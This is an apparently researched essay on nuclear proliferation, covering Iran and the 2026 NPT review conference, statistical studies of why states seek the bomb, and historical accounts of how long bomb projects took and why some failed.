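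Iran told the IAEA in November that it would not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, the Associated Press reported. It also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Both wars followed critical IAEA findings, though the findings did not necessarily cause them. Other governments may still decide that telling inspectors where their nuclear material is can help an enemy choose targets. If so, preventive strikes weaken the inspections that the NPT depends on.

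Iran's intentions are harder to establish. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in November that the country's nuclear doctrine had not changed, and that Russia and China opposed changing it. Hindustan Times' *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* adds that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not overturned his father's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. But American intelligence agencies believe he is more interested in acquiring them than his father was, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*.

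Support for a bomb has also become more open. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the government to study leaving the NPT. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that a withdrawal bill has been before parliament since late March, though Iran remains in the treaty. According to Sharifi's *With War In Limbo*, Iranian supporters of a bomb think the country has already suffered the consequences of building one and needs a deterrent, while opponents warn that leaving the treaty or trying to build a weapon would bring more strikes before Iran could finish. The attacks have therefore given Iran more reason to want a bomb but also made trying to build one more dangerous, and it is not yet clear which effect will matter more.

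### The treaty and America's allies in 2026

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. The dispute over Iran dominated the conference, which ended without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) says the chairman did not name the countries responsible for the failure. The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to justify unlawful attacks.

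Delegates had already weakened the text in search of a compromise. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) thinks such conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, because one such dispute has now blocked agreement three times in a row.

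The treaty remains in force even if a conference ends without an agreed document, and members did not leave after earlier failures. On Kaplow's account, Iran's conduct should worry the other members more than a failed conference, because they watch whether others keep their promises. An Iranian withdrawal followed by a bomb would be a much more serious test of the treaty.

Some of America's allies are discussing nuclear weapons of their own. In *Thinking Nuclear* (2022), Toby Dalton, Karl Friedhoff and Lami Kim found that 71 per cent of South Koreans supported a national nuclear weapon. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might need one if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT, and the United States agreed to consult his government more closely on nuclear planning. Yoon said at the time that his country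 could build a bomb within a year, but that this would involve difficult political and economic choices. Miller and Gerzhoy would expect such caution from a government that depends on the United States. In Poland, Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that the country should seek the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons.

Washington has become more willing to let South Korea move closer to being able to build nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Washington approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines and backed a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing, the technologies it pressed Seoul to forgo in the 1970s. The NPT allows members to remove nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines. Kaplow argued in *The Canary in the Nuclear Submarine* (2015) that a state using this exemption today would in effect be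 admitting to a weapons programme. He also warned that if one state used the exemption for real submarines, others could find it easier to abuse.

### Restraint and lack of interest

The main objection to crediting outside pressure is that most states never wanted a bomb. By Bleek's count, only about 31 countries explored one, which leaves around 160 that did not. Most of those had no enemy that a bomb would have helped against, or no realistic way to build one. Robichaud himself thinks there are so few nuclear states mainly because most governments weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and decided against the bomb. He suspects the shared belief that states should not acquire nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats.

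Some governments may look uninterested in nuclear weapons only because they have a reliable ally or because their officials know that sanctions would damage the economy. The best evidence that outside pressure restrains states comes from governments that changed course when the pressure changed, as South Korea and Taiwan did. In both countries, somebody still wanted the option after the government had renounced it. South Korean scientists, for example, carried out small undeclared experiments with plutonium in 1982 and uranium in 2000, though the IAEA found no sign that these had continued.

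Four states on McNamara's 1963 list never built a bomb, and their reasons differed. West Germany is a strong example of a state held back by outside pressure. Australia's interest faded after John Gorton lost office in 1971. Sweden had no American guarantee to lose, and it accepted American reactor fuel that was subject to inspection partly because of the cost. Japan has had American protection since 1952, so nobody knows whether it would have gone without a bomb if it had lacked that protection.

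## Whether statistics can settle why states proliferate

Historians can find a good reason why West Germany, Australia, Sweden and Japan each went without the bomb, but they can find a reason for nearly any country's choice. Researchers try to avoid this problem by using statistics to compare all countries at once, including those that faced serious threats and didn't seek the bomb. If threats drive proliferation, threatened countries should seek the bomb more often than safe ones. Researchers can test explanations based on leaders, industry, allies and treaties in the same way.

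### One row per country per year

Most of these studies start from a table in which each row is one country in one year. Sweden in 1955 is one row and Sweden in 1956 is the next. One column records the outcome, such as whether the country had a weapons programme that year. The other columns record things that might explain it, such as the country's wealth, rivals, allies and type of government. The researcher then estimates how much the chance of the outcome changes with each of these while the others stay the same. A common way to do this is the logit model:

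ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, so p / (1 − p) is the odds. The x's are the country's characteristics, and the b's are the weights that best fit the data. In this basic form, each characteristic multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the country's other characteristics. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Tripling the odds raises a probability of 0.2 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, and a probability of 50 per cent to 75 per cent.

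The current run of studies began with Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). They divided the path to the bomb into stages and used both a hazard model, the type Kroenig later used for foreign assistance, and a multinomial logit, which extends the formula above to outcomes with more than two categories. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's security guarantee and weak ties to the world economy. These results give some support to the security view, the supply-side view and Solingen's argument about foreign markets.

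Datasets like this contain many observations but few new weapons programmes. Miller's figures on nuclear power cover 6,198 country-years and only fifteen such programmes. Most of the other country-years record a country that did nothing, usually in much the same circumstances as the year before. A researcher would learn very little from another thousand of these about why the fifteen governments acted. One or two disputed cases can therefore change a result that seems to rest on thousands of observations.

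### What Jo and Gartzke estimated

*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), the article Jo and Gartzke's codebook was written for, covers 4,697 country-years from 1939 to 1992. Jo and Gartzke model having a programme separately from having a weapon, which is sensible because the reasons for trying may differ from the reasons for succeeding. Their weapon model takes into account that a state needs a programme before it can have a bomb. The table gives their main estimates, with the change in odds calculated from the probabilities.

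| What changes | Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity rises from the average to the maximum | Has a programme | 0.046 | 0.188 | 4.8 |
| Capacity rises from the average to the maximum | Has a weapon | 0.553 | 0.560 | 1.03 |
| Conventional threat increases | Has a weapon | 0.557 | 0.880 | 5.8 |
| The state has a nuclear-armed ally | Has a weapon | 0.615 | 0.456 | 0.5 |

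The seven-point capacity index covers resources such as uranium deposits, engineers and electricity. In a given year, a country with average capacity has about a one in 22 chance of having a programme, compared with nearly one in five for a country with a perfect score. The same increase in capacity hardly affects whether a state has a weapon. The high starting point does not explain this, because that probability starts near one half, where probabilities are easiest to move.

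This result seems to contradict Kroenig's finding that industrial capacity makes a country about 31 times as likely to acquire the bomb. But his main model compares all countries that lack the bomb, so his figure combines the effect of capacity on trying with its effect on succeeding. States that launch programmes usually have a fair amount of industry already, so capacity varies less among the states in Jo and Gartzke's second model. Their index also gives points for ore and engineers but not for a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, which is the hard part. The result is therefore good evidence that general industrial resources do not separate successful programmes from failed ones, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of technical skill.

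The estimate for conventional threat supports the security view more than any other in the table, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from studying possession instead of the decision to acquire. Counting from their first tests, the five official nuclear powers had possessed weapons for a combined 195 country-years by 1992, but each decided to build a bomb only once. The United States in 1980 counts as a nuclear state with a dangerous rival, but that rivalry cannot explain why Roosevelt started the Manhattan Project. Nuclear states' weapons may even cause some of the threats they face.

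Having a nuclear-armed ally roughly halves a state's odds of having nuclear weapons, as the security view predicts. It is unclear from this estimate whether the ally does so by making the state feel safe or, as Gerzhoy argues, by threatening to abandon it.

Jo and Gartzke find that a state facing a nuclear-armed rival is less likely to have a nuclear weapons programme and less likely to have a weapon. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the chain reaction Sagan described, in which each new bomb makes the next state want one. One possible explanation, from Debs and Monteiro, is that a state with a powerful enemy may expect an attack before it can finish a bomb. Another is that many states with nuclear rivals were small countries that had fallen out with a superpower and had no hope of matching it. Both explanations still contradict the simple version of the theory, in which a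 nuclear threat is enough to make a state seek its own bomb. But the estimate is an average, so it doesn't rule out that China's test influenced India. It is also compatible with Pakistan's decision in 1972, when the danger from India was still conventional.

### Why the treaty's effect is so hard to measure

Jo and Gartzke also found that members of the NPT were less likely to have weapons programmes. But governments choose whether to join, and one that doesn't want the bomb gives up nothing by promising not to build it, so this correlation doesn't show that the treaty works.

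An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose 20 of 100 states want the bomb, and each of those 20 has a 10 per cent chance of starting a programme in a given year. The other 80 never start one. Suppose also that the treaty changes no state's behaviour, and that all 80 uninterested states join it, along with five of the 20 that want the bomb.

| | States | States that want the bomb | Expected new programmes a year | Annual rate |
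|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty members | 85 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Non-members | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 10% |

Members start programmes at about one-seventeenth of the rate of non-members, although the treaty has done nothing. This is called a selection effect.

The treaty's real membership is more mixed. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, distinguishes several kinds of member. Some governments never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies, or to get civilian technology, and then found that inspections and the threat of punishment kept them from building it. A government may also inherit membership from its predecessors and regret it, but hesitate to leave because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains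 all but the first kind. Outsiders cannot tell the kinds apart, because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to pretend it doesn't.

Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied directly which states join the NPT. They concluded in 2007 that countries facing security threats were unlikely to sign and that countries needing energy were likely to. A research memo from the Stanton Foundation (2019) objects that this does not match the history of several advanced nuclear states, that the result depends largely on including every state in the world, and that the analysis ignores the difference between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The last objection matters because some governments signed years before they ratified, and their internal debate may have taken place in between.

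In a 2016 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with selection. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year. They then matched country-years of members with those of non-members that otherwise looked very similar, including in this estimated likelihood. In the matched data, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, nearly a sixfold difference.

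Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that they cannot measure a government's desire for the bomb perfectly. They argue that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result, and CSIS regards this as a reason to take the finding seriously. But the most likely hidden factor is a secret wish for the bomb, and its effect could well be large. In the invented example, it produces the whole gap between members and non-members. The matched estimate is still much better than a simple comparison and makes it harder to dismiss the treaty as one that only attracts states with no interest in the bomb, but the sixfold figure itself deserves less confidence.

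Earlier studies disagree more than this one result suggests. Of the thirteen studies of the treaty that Fuhrmann and Lupu list, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS suspects that the treaty's effect on proliferation is what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question, one that more data of the same kind could not answer. A researcher would need either to see the same history unfold without the treaty or to have countries assigned to it at random.

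Comparing members with non-members also misses any effect the treaty has on everybody. If India had held back because it felt safer once most of its neighbours had joined, such a study would count this as restraint by a non-member and make the treaty look less useful. Jo and Gartzke tried to measure the treaty's effect on the whole world and found no sign that it had deterred proliferation. This effect is even harder to estimate, because the treaty came into force only once, in 1970, and much else changed in the following years.

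### Disputed dates and missing causes

All of these estimates depend on the dates researchers choose for when each programme began and when each state got the bomb. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, argue that both dates are ambiguous and that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold with different ones.

Experts disagree even about when a programme ends, which ought to be easier to date than its start. The traditional marker is a state's first nuclear test. *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (Hymans 2010) reports that analysts have increasingly used a different marker, the accumulation of a "significant quantity" of fissile material, which is roughly enough for one bomb. By the IAEA's assessment, North Korea had probably passed that point by 1992, but it did not test a bomb until 2006. A study that dates success by the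 first test therefore has to explain why North Korea succeeded under Kim Jong Il, while one that uses fissile material has to explain why it succeeded under his father, in a very different international situation.

The choice of dates can change results considerably. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, the gap that Way and Weeks found between personalist dictatorships and other regimes shrinks from more than threefold to twofold. The direction of the difference stays the same, which is reassuring, but a policymaker deciding how much to worry about a new dictator would get quite different advice.

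Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because studies that use the same list of weapons programmes repeat its mistakes. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of statistical studies of proliferation in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, note that most of the contributors use or improve on the measures developed by Singh and Way and by Jo and Gartzke.

Montgomery and Sagan's second complaint is that most studies omit prestige and the power of nuclear bureaucracies, which are hard to quantify, and test only what researchers can count, such as rivalries, alliances and electricity output. These studies therefore cannot test theories about bureaucrats like Bhabha. Researchers also often use poor proxies for the factors they do include. Montgomery and Sagan use the Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought in 1999 after both had tested nuclear weapons, to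 illustrate the danger of relying on ready-made datasets. They advise more study of the cases that the models get wrong and warn against rushing statistical results into policy.

### Testing the models on cases they have not seen

A model can fit past cases very well and still not generalise to new ones. With a few dozen possible causes and about fifteen programmes to explain, some combination is bound to fit by luck. Statistical significance offers little protection if researchers have tried many combinations, and it doesn't show which causes matter most. When analysts at PNNL, an American government laboratory, reused Singh and Way's data, they could see which variables were significant but not their relative importance.

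Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, took 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant and put them through three tests.

Extreme bounds analysis checks whether a result depends on what else is in the model. To test the effect of military disputes, for example, a researcher estimates it many times, each time with a different set of other variables. If disputes raise the risk of proliferation in nearly every version, the finding is robust. If the effect disappears or changes direction when wealth replaces trade in the model, the original author may have picked a favourable version.

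Cross-validation tests how well a model predicts cases it was not fitted to. The researcher splits the data into parts, fits the model on all but one, and uses it to predict the outcomes in the part left out. After repeating this for each part, the researcher compares the predictions with what happened. Adding a variable should improve the predictions if it reflects a real and stable pattern, but not if it only fits the quirks of a few cases.

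A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the data with a series of questions, such as whether a country has a rival and, if so, whether it has a nuclear-armed ally. Each tree uses a random sample of the data and considers a random selection of variables at each split. Because the method does not assume that each cause multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, it can find patterns in which one cause matters only when another is present.

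The results were poor on all three tests. Only a minority of the variables gave strong explanations of past proliferation, and fewer still improved predictions. In their reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight (2023) say he found, among other things, that existing studies predict little better than an extremely simple model. They agree with most of the criticism and dispute only that it is new, because they think specialists already knew how limited these studies were.

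Predictions may be poor partly because the causes of proliferation have changed. The usual method assumes that a rival or an ally had the same effect in 1950 as in 2000. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow drops this assumption. He fits a model to data from a limited span of years, tests how well it predicts other periods, then repeats this with later spans. If the causes were constant, a model built on early decades should predict later decades about as well as early ones. He finds that the causes have shifted. He had expected this because nuclear technology has become easier to get, the Cold War has ended and the NPT now exists. Programmes have also tended to take longer.

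A shorter span contains fewer cases, so this method makes the shortage of data worse. Miller's fifteen new programmes occurred over 47 years, or about three a decade. When a model built on a few programmes fails to predict the next few, the causes may have changed, or the model may have fitted mostly noise. Kaplow's general conclusion is plausible on other grounds, since a government that started a programme in 1950 had no NPT to break and no IAEA inspectors to deceive, but the details of what changed and when are less certain.

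If he is right, Jo and Gartzke's estimates describe conditions that ended at about the same time as their data. It may also have become harder to define what the models should predict. In a paper presented in 2019, Kaplow suggested that states are now more likely to stop just short of having a weapon than to run a secret programme. A government that stops there may never count as pursuing the bomb.

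### Whether a poor forecast refutes a cause

Bell does not claim that the 31 variables have no effect. A real cause can be of little use for prediction, especially when the outcome is rare. Suppose a condition raises a country's chance of starting a programme tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 per cent a year. This is a very large effect, but 49 out of 50 country-years with that condition will still pass without a new programme. Someone making yes-or-no forecasts would therefore be right most often by always saying no, whether or not they knew about the condition.

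The rarity of programmes only partly explains why models predict them poorly. A fairer test is whether a model assigns higher risks to countries that later start programmes, and including a factor with a tenfold effect should help it do so. When it doesn't, the most likely explanation is often that the effect was smaller than the original study reported or came from two or three cases.

Good prediction does not establish a cause either. In the invented example about the treaty, refusing to join is an excellent sign that a state will start a programme, even though joining changes nobody's behaviour. An intelligence analyst could use that sign, but a diplomat would be wrong to conclude that persuading the remaining states to join would stop them from building bombs. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) make a similar distinction between explaining and predicting, and set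 out to build a model that predicts. They look for "triggers", the conditions under which countries are most likely to move from having the capacity for a bomb to a full effort to build one. Kaplow has since proposed a proliferation risk score for individual countries, which he presents as an aid to ordinary analysis and not a replacement for it.

Solingen and Malnight add that a variable may fail because it measures the wrong thing. Threats influence policy only through how leaders see them, so a count of armed rivals may miss what matters. Trade as a share of the economy, which researchers have used to test Solingen's own theory about leaders who depend on foreign markets, has a similar problem. President Park turned South Korea towards exports in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so by this measure he would be wrongly classed as inward-looking. Solingen and Malnight also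 object that most models simply add causes together. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, for example, a threat leads to a bomb only if the state is also strong or has a protector it half trusts. A model that estimates one average effect of threats will mix the states where threats matter with the many where they don't.

These are fair points, but they can be used to defend any theory against any result. They carry more weight when someone builds the better measure and tests it, as Way and Weeks did when they separated personalist dictators from the rest. Even their test was not clean, because the few cases that suggested the idea, such as Gaddafi's, also provided much of the evidence for it. There have been so few nuclear programmes that hardly any fresh cases remain for testing a new theory.

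The most reliable findings are those that several methods support. Singh and Way, Jo and Gartzke, and Kroenig all find that states with a nuclear-armed protector are less likely to proliferate, and South Korea's history is consistent with this. They also find that threats from other states matter, although the puzzle about nuclear rivals shows that the effect depends on the kind of threat. Industrial capacity helps explain which states try to acquire nuclear weapons. The size of each effect and any ranking of the theories are much less certain, because the datasets measure alliances and electricity far better than ambition or fear.

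## How long it takes to build a bomb, and why

Most of this statistical work concerns which governments try to build a bomb, rather than how long they then take. Many experts expected that time to shrink as knowledge spread. In 1976 the strategist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making nuclear bombs. Hymans's 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* found that bomb projects had instead become slower and failed more often.

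### Seventeen projects

Hymans lists 17 dedicated projects, taking most of his dates from Singh and Way. He counts from the decision to pursue a bomb until the first successful test, or until the state had usable weapons if it did not test. For failed projects, he counts until the government gave up.

| State | Start | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Success |
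| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | Success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Gave up |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Gave up |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Success |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Gave up |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Gave up |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Success |
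| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Gave up |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 when Hymans wrote | Unresolved |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Gave up |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, in an average of 7.6 years. Only three of the ten begun later have succeeded, and those three took an average of 17.3 years.

The perfect early record depends on which projects count. Hymans's list leaves out Germany and Japan, whose wartime projects failed. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), an official American history, the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and the Japanese project lost its priority as shortages grew. Other lists also include early programmes in Egypt, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. Adding all six lowers the early success rate from seven out of seven to seven out of thirteen, which is still better than three out of ten, but by much less.

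The 17-year average is also fragile, because it rests on three very different projects. Without North Korea it falls to 11.5 years, and without South Africa it rises to 23.5. It also depends on the dates chosen, as the next table shows. Pakistan could count as finished in 1987, when, according to the Acronym Institute, Abdul Qadeer Khan told an Indian journalist that Pakistan was able to build nuclear weapons. North Korea's finishing date could be 1992, if having enough plutonium for a bomb counts, or 2006, if a first test is required. Hymans uses 2009 because he considers the 2006 test a failure.

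| Dates used | Pakistan | South Africa | North Korea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hymans's dates | 18 | 5 | 29 | 17.3 |
| North Korea finishes with its 2006 test | 18 | 5 | 26 | 16.3 |
| Pakistan finishes in 1987, North Korea in 1992 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Pakistan finishes with its 1998 tests, South Africa starts in 1971 | 26 | 8 | 29 | 21.0 |

The early average depends less on which dates are used. If Israel finished in 1967 and India only in 1988, when it had usable weapons, the average rises from 7.6 to 8.7 years. So the later projects do seem to have taken longer, but the difference could be anywhere from slightly longer to nearly three times as long.

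These figures also include years when little work took place. India's scientists lost time when Vikram Sarabhai stopped their preparations, and North Korea froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with the United States. Some of the 29 years therefore reflect diplomacy rather than engineering difficulty. But an average of successful projects also leaves out Libya, which tried for 33 years and never came close to building a bomb.

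### What speed cost the first two states

The two fastest projects were enormous. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts American spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the country spent on the war. About 80 per cent went on plants to make fissile material, and 4 per cent went on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

The usual figure of 125,000 workers for the Manhattan Project is the number employed at its peak, in June 1944. Turnover was high, and construction at Hanford lost about a fifth of its workforce every month. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or about one American in 250.

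The Manhattan Project spent much of its money on alternatives in case one method failed. Nobody knew which method of enrichment would work on an industrial scale. Gosling notes that with the 1940 electromagnetic method, a single instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. The project built plants for three enrichment methods at once, as well as the Hanford reactors for plutonium. The two largest enrichment plants together cost $990 million, more than half of the project's total spending. The project also spent $27 million on making heavy water in case the graphite in the Hanford reactors proved unsuitable, but hardly used it. A government with more time could have waited to see which method worked best and built only that one.

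In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked the records and found that the enrichment complex at Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of all the power generated in the United States in August 1945, its busiest month. This is less than many accounts suggest. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, wrote that the complex used one-seventh. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the complex's share of the regional supplier's capacity.

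The Soviet Union mobilised on a similar scale. Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge in August 1945, and Beria supervised the first test four years later, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb. Many of them had no choice. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* describes how the security police sent deported Crimean Tatars and skilled prisoners to mine uranium in Central Asia in 1945. About 60,000 convicts worked at the plutonium centre near Chelyabinsk, according to CIA documents quoted in The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

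The Soviets needed this labour partly because their ore was poor. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the United States controlled nearly all the ore containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. The Soviets also had German specialists and information from spies, and they knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known.

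### Why the forecasts were wrong

The CIA's first estimate, in October 1946, was that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis made the forecast less accurate, and by July 1948 analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. The National Security Archive found that some analysts remained so cut off from the scientific evidence that they gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

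Steury traces the error mainly to the analysts' estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on pre-war geological surveys and thought the Soviet Union had too little usable ore. They also trusted Western export controls to keep essential equipment out. Early in 1947 a source in East Germany reported that a factory there was making 30 tons of purified calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Only a uranium programme could have used so much calcium, which was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that known reserves could not support such a programme and that it must be going badly. In fact the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

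One calculation, made in June 1947, was off by only five months. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. If they then matched the American pace, they would have a bomb in January 1950. The analysts treated this as the earliest conceivable date, but the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

American and Israeli forecasts about Iran, by contrast, have been too early. According to Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, most official estimates in the 1990s put an Iranian bomb no later than 2000. Later estimates moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. He thinks analysts go wrong because they count equipment and ignore how well a state can use it. That criticism is fair, but forecasters also had to guess whether Iran's leaders wanted to finish a bomb. According to the IAEA, Iran ended its organised weapons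 programme in 2003.

### Leaders who ruin their own projects

Hymans argues that a bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers who work carefully, cooperate and admit mistakes. Managers get this from them by respecting their professional judgement. In a state with strong institutions, rules and established habits protect technical staff from politicians. Where institutions are weak, a ruler who wants quick results can threaten or bribe the scientists directly. They respond by hiding problems, blaming one another and doing only what they are told, so pushing them harder slows the project further.

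This would explain the slowdown because most early projects were in developed states and most later ones were in developing states. The average time would have risen even if the bomb had become no harder to build, because different countries were trying to build it. Many of the states best able to build one quickly, such as West Germany and Japan, chose not to.

Stalin's Soviet Union looks like a serious exception, since the head of the secret police ran the project. Hymans relies on the historian David Holloway, who found that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy within the police system that managed them. China's project, in Hymans's view, went well when the Communist Party kept Mao at a distance and badly when it did not. Both readings are plausible, but they show how flexible the theory can be. Hymans admits that the quality of state institutions is hard to measure precisely, and a researcher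 who already knows that a project succeeded may be too quick to conclude that someone protected its scientists.

### What went wrong in Iraq and Libya

Iraq is Hymans's clearest example. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released the country's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge of a weapons project. Hymans thinks that the attack stirred the scientists' patriotism and that they made good progress for a while.

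Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. He set impossible deadlines, made rival teams repeat each other's work and demanded sudden changes of method. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first working machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the team produced an expensive rotor that cracked on its first test run. Hymans says that Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without making any weapon-grade uranium, though Kroenig puts the cost at many billions.

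Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who spent a decade gathering evidence from archives and fieldwork, agrees that weak institutions damaged the project. But in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she argues that Saddam interfered too little rather than too much. He knew nothing about nuclear science and had weakened the institutions that could have checked his scientists' work. In 1985 the scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they finally blamed the delay on another agency, which turned out to be Kamel's, Saddam gave Kamel the whole project.

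On her account, the project began to progress after the 1987 reorganisation. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. She thinks Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

The timing favours her explanation for the early years. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), reviewing Hymans's book, dates Kamel's disruption of the project from May 1987, so his bullying cannot explain the slow progress of the previous six years. The later years are harder to judge. Even Hymans thinks a motivated team could probably have produced a bomb with Iraq's equipment within a couple of years. He doubts that the exhausted, divided scientists of 1991 could have done it, but the Gulf War ended the project before this could be tested.

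Libya's program is a much clearer case of failure from internal causes. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and the country had so few scientists that the government could not easily dismiss those who stayed at home. Braut-Hegghammer describes laboratories where neither the telephones nor the photocopiers worked. Staff left some equipment unopened for fear that the unsteady power supply would break it, and sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes. Inspectors who arrived after Gaddafi gave up the program in 2003 found much of what he had bought from Khan's network still in its packing crates.

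The two accounts make different predictions about a dictator who leaves his scientists alone. He should do better if meddling is the problem and worse if neglect is. Anyone who counts both as bad management can explain nearly any failure in a dictatorship, but only after it has happened.

### North Korea as a test

North Korea should have failed according to Hymans's theory, because he considers its government an ideal example of the kind of personal rule that ruins complex projects. In 2012 he considered even its 2009 test barely a success and expected slow progress at best. By the end of 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, the last with a yield of well over 100 kilotons, and had tested missiles that could reach the United States. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), an article co-written by political scientist Vipin Narang, calls the country a clear outlier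 for the theory.

Braut-Hegghammer avoids the problem by classifying North Korea as a strong state. The article calls this debatable, because the state could not prevent a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people in the 1990s. A government may be able to run one favoured project well while the rest of the country falls apart. If so, a general measure of a state's institutions does not reliably predict how its bomb project will go.

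### Hiding, export controls, poverty and urgency

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) gives an explanation that depends less on management. It distinguishes four ways of seeking a bomb and argues that the choice affects the chance of success. Sprinters build openly and as fast as they can, because nobody can stop them. States in sheltered pursuit rely on a powerful ally that tolerates the project. Hiders work in secret because they have no such protection. Hedgers develop the ability to build a bomb without deciding to build one.

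MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* gives his classification of the successful states, which can be combined with Hymans's dates.

| Strategy | Successful states | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, France, China, India | 6.3 |
| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 20.7 |
| Hiding | South Africa | 5 |

Secrecy probably slows a project. Narang told MIT, in a profile reposted as IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), that hiding will "force inefficiencies into the process" and give others time to discover it. Saddam's ban on foreign help is a good example, and when Kamel broke it, his purchases began to attract attention abroad. Iraq, Libya and Syria all tried to hide and failed. But South Africa hid its project and finished faster than most sprinters. The sprinters were also mostly large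 or industrialised countries, so we can't tell from the table how much of their speed came from working openly and how much from having more factories and engineers. India fits the sprinter category poorly, since Sagan found no evidence that it ever ran a crash programme.

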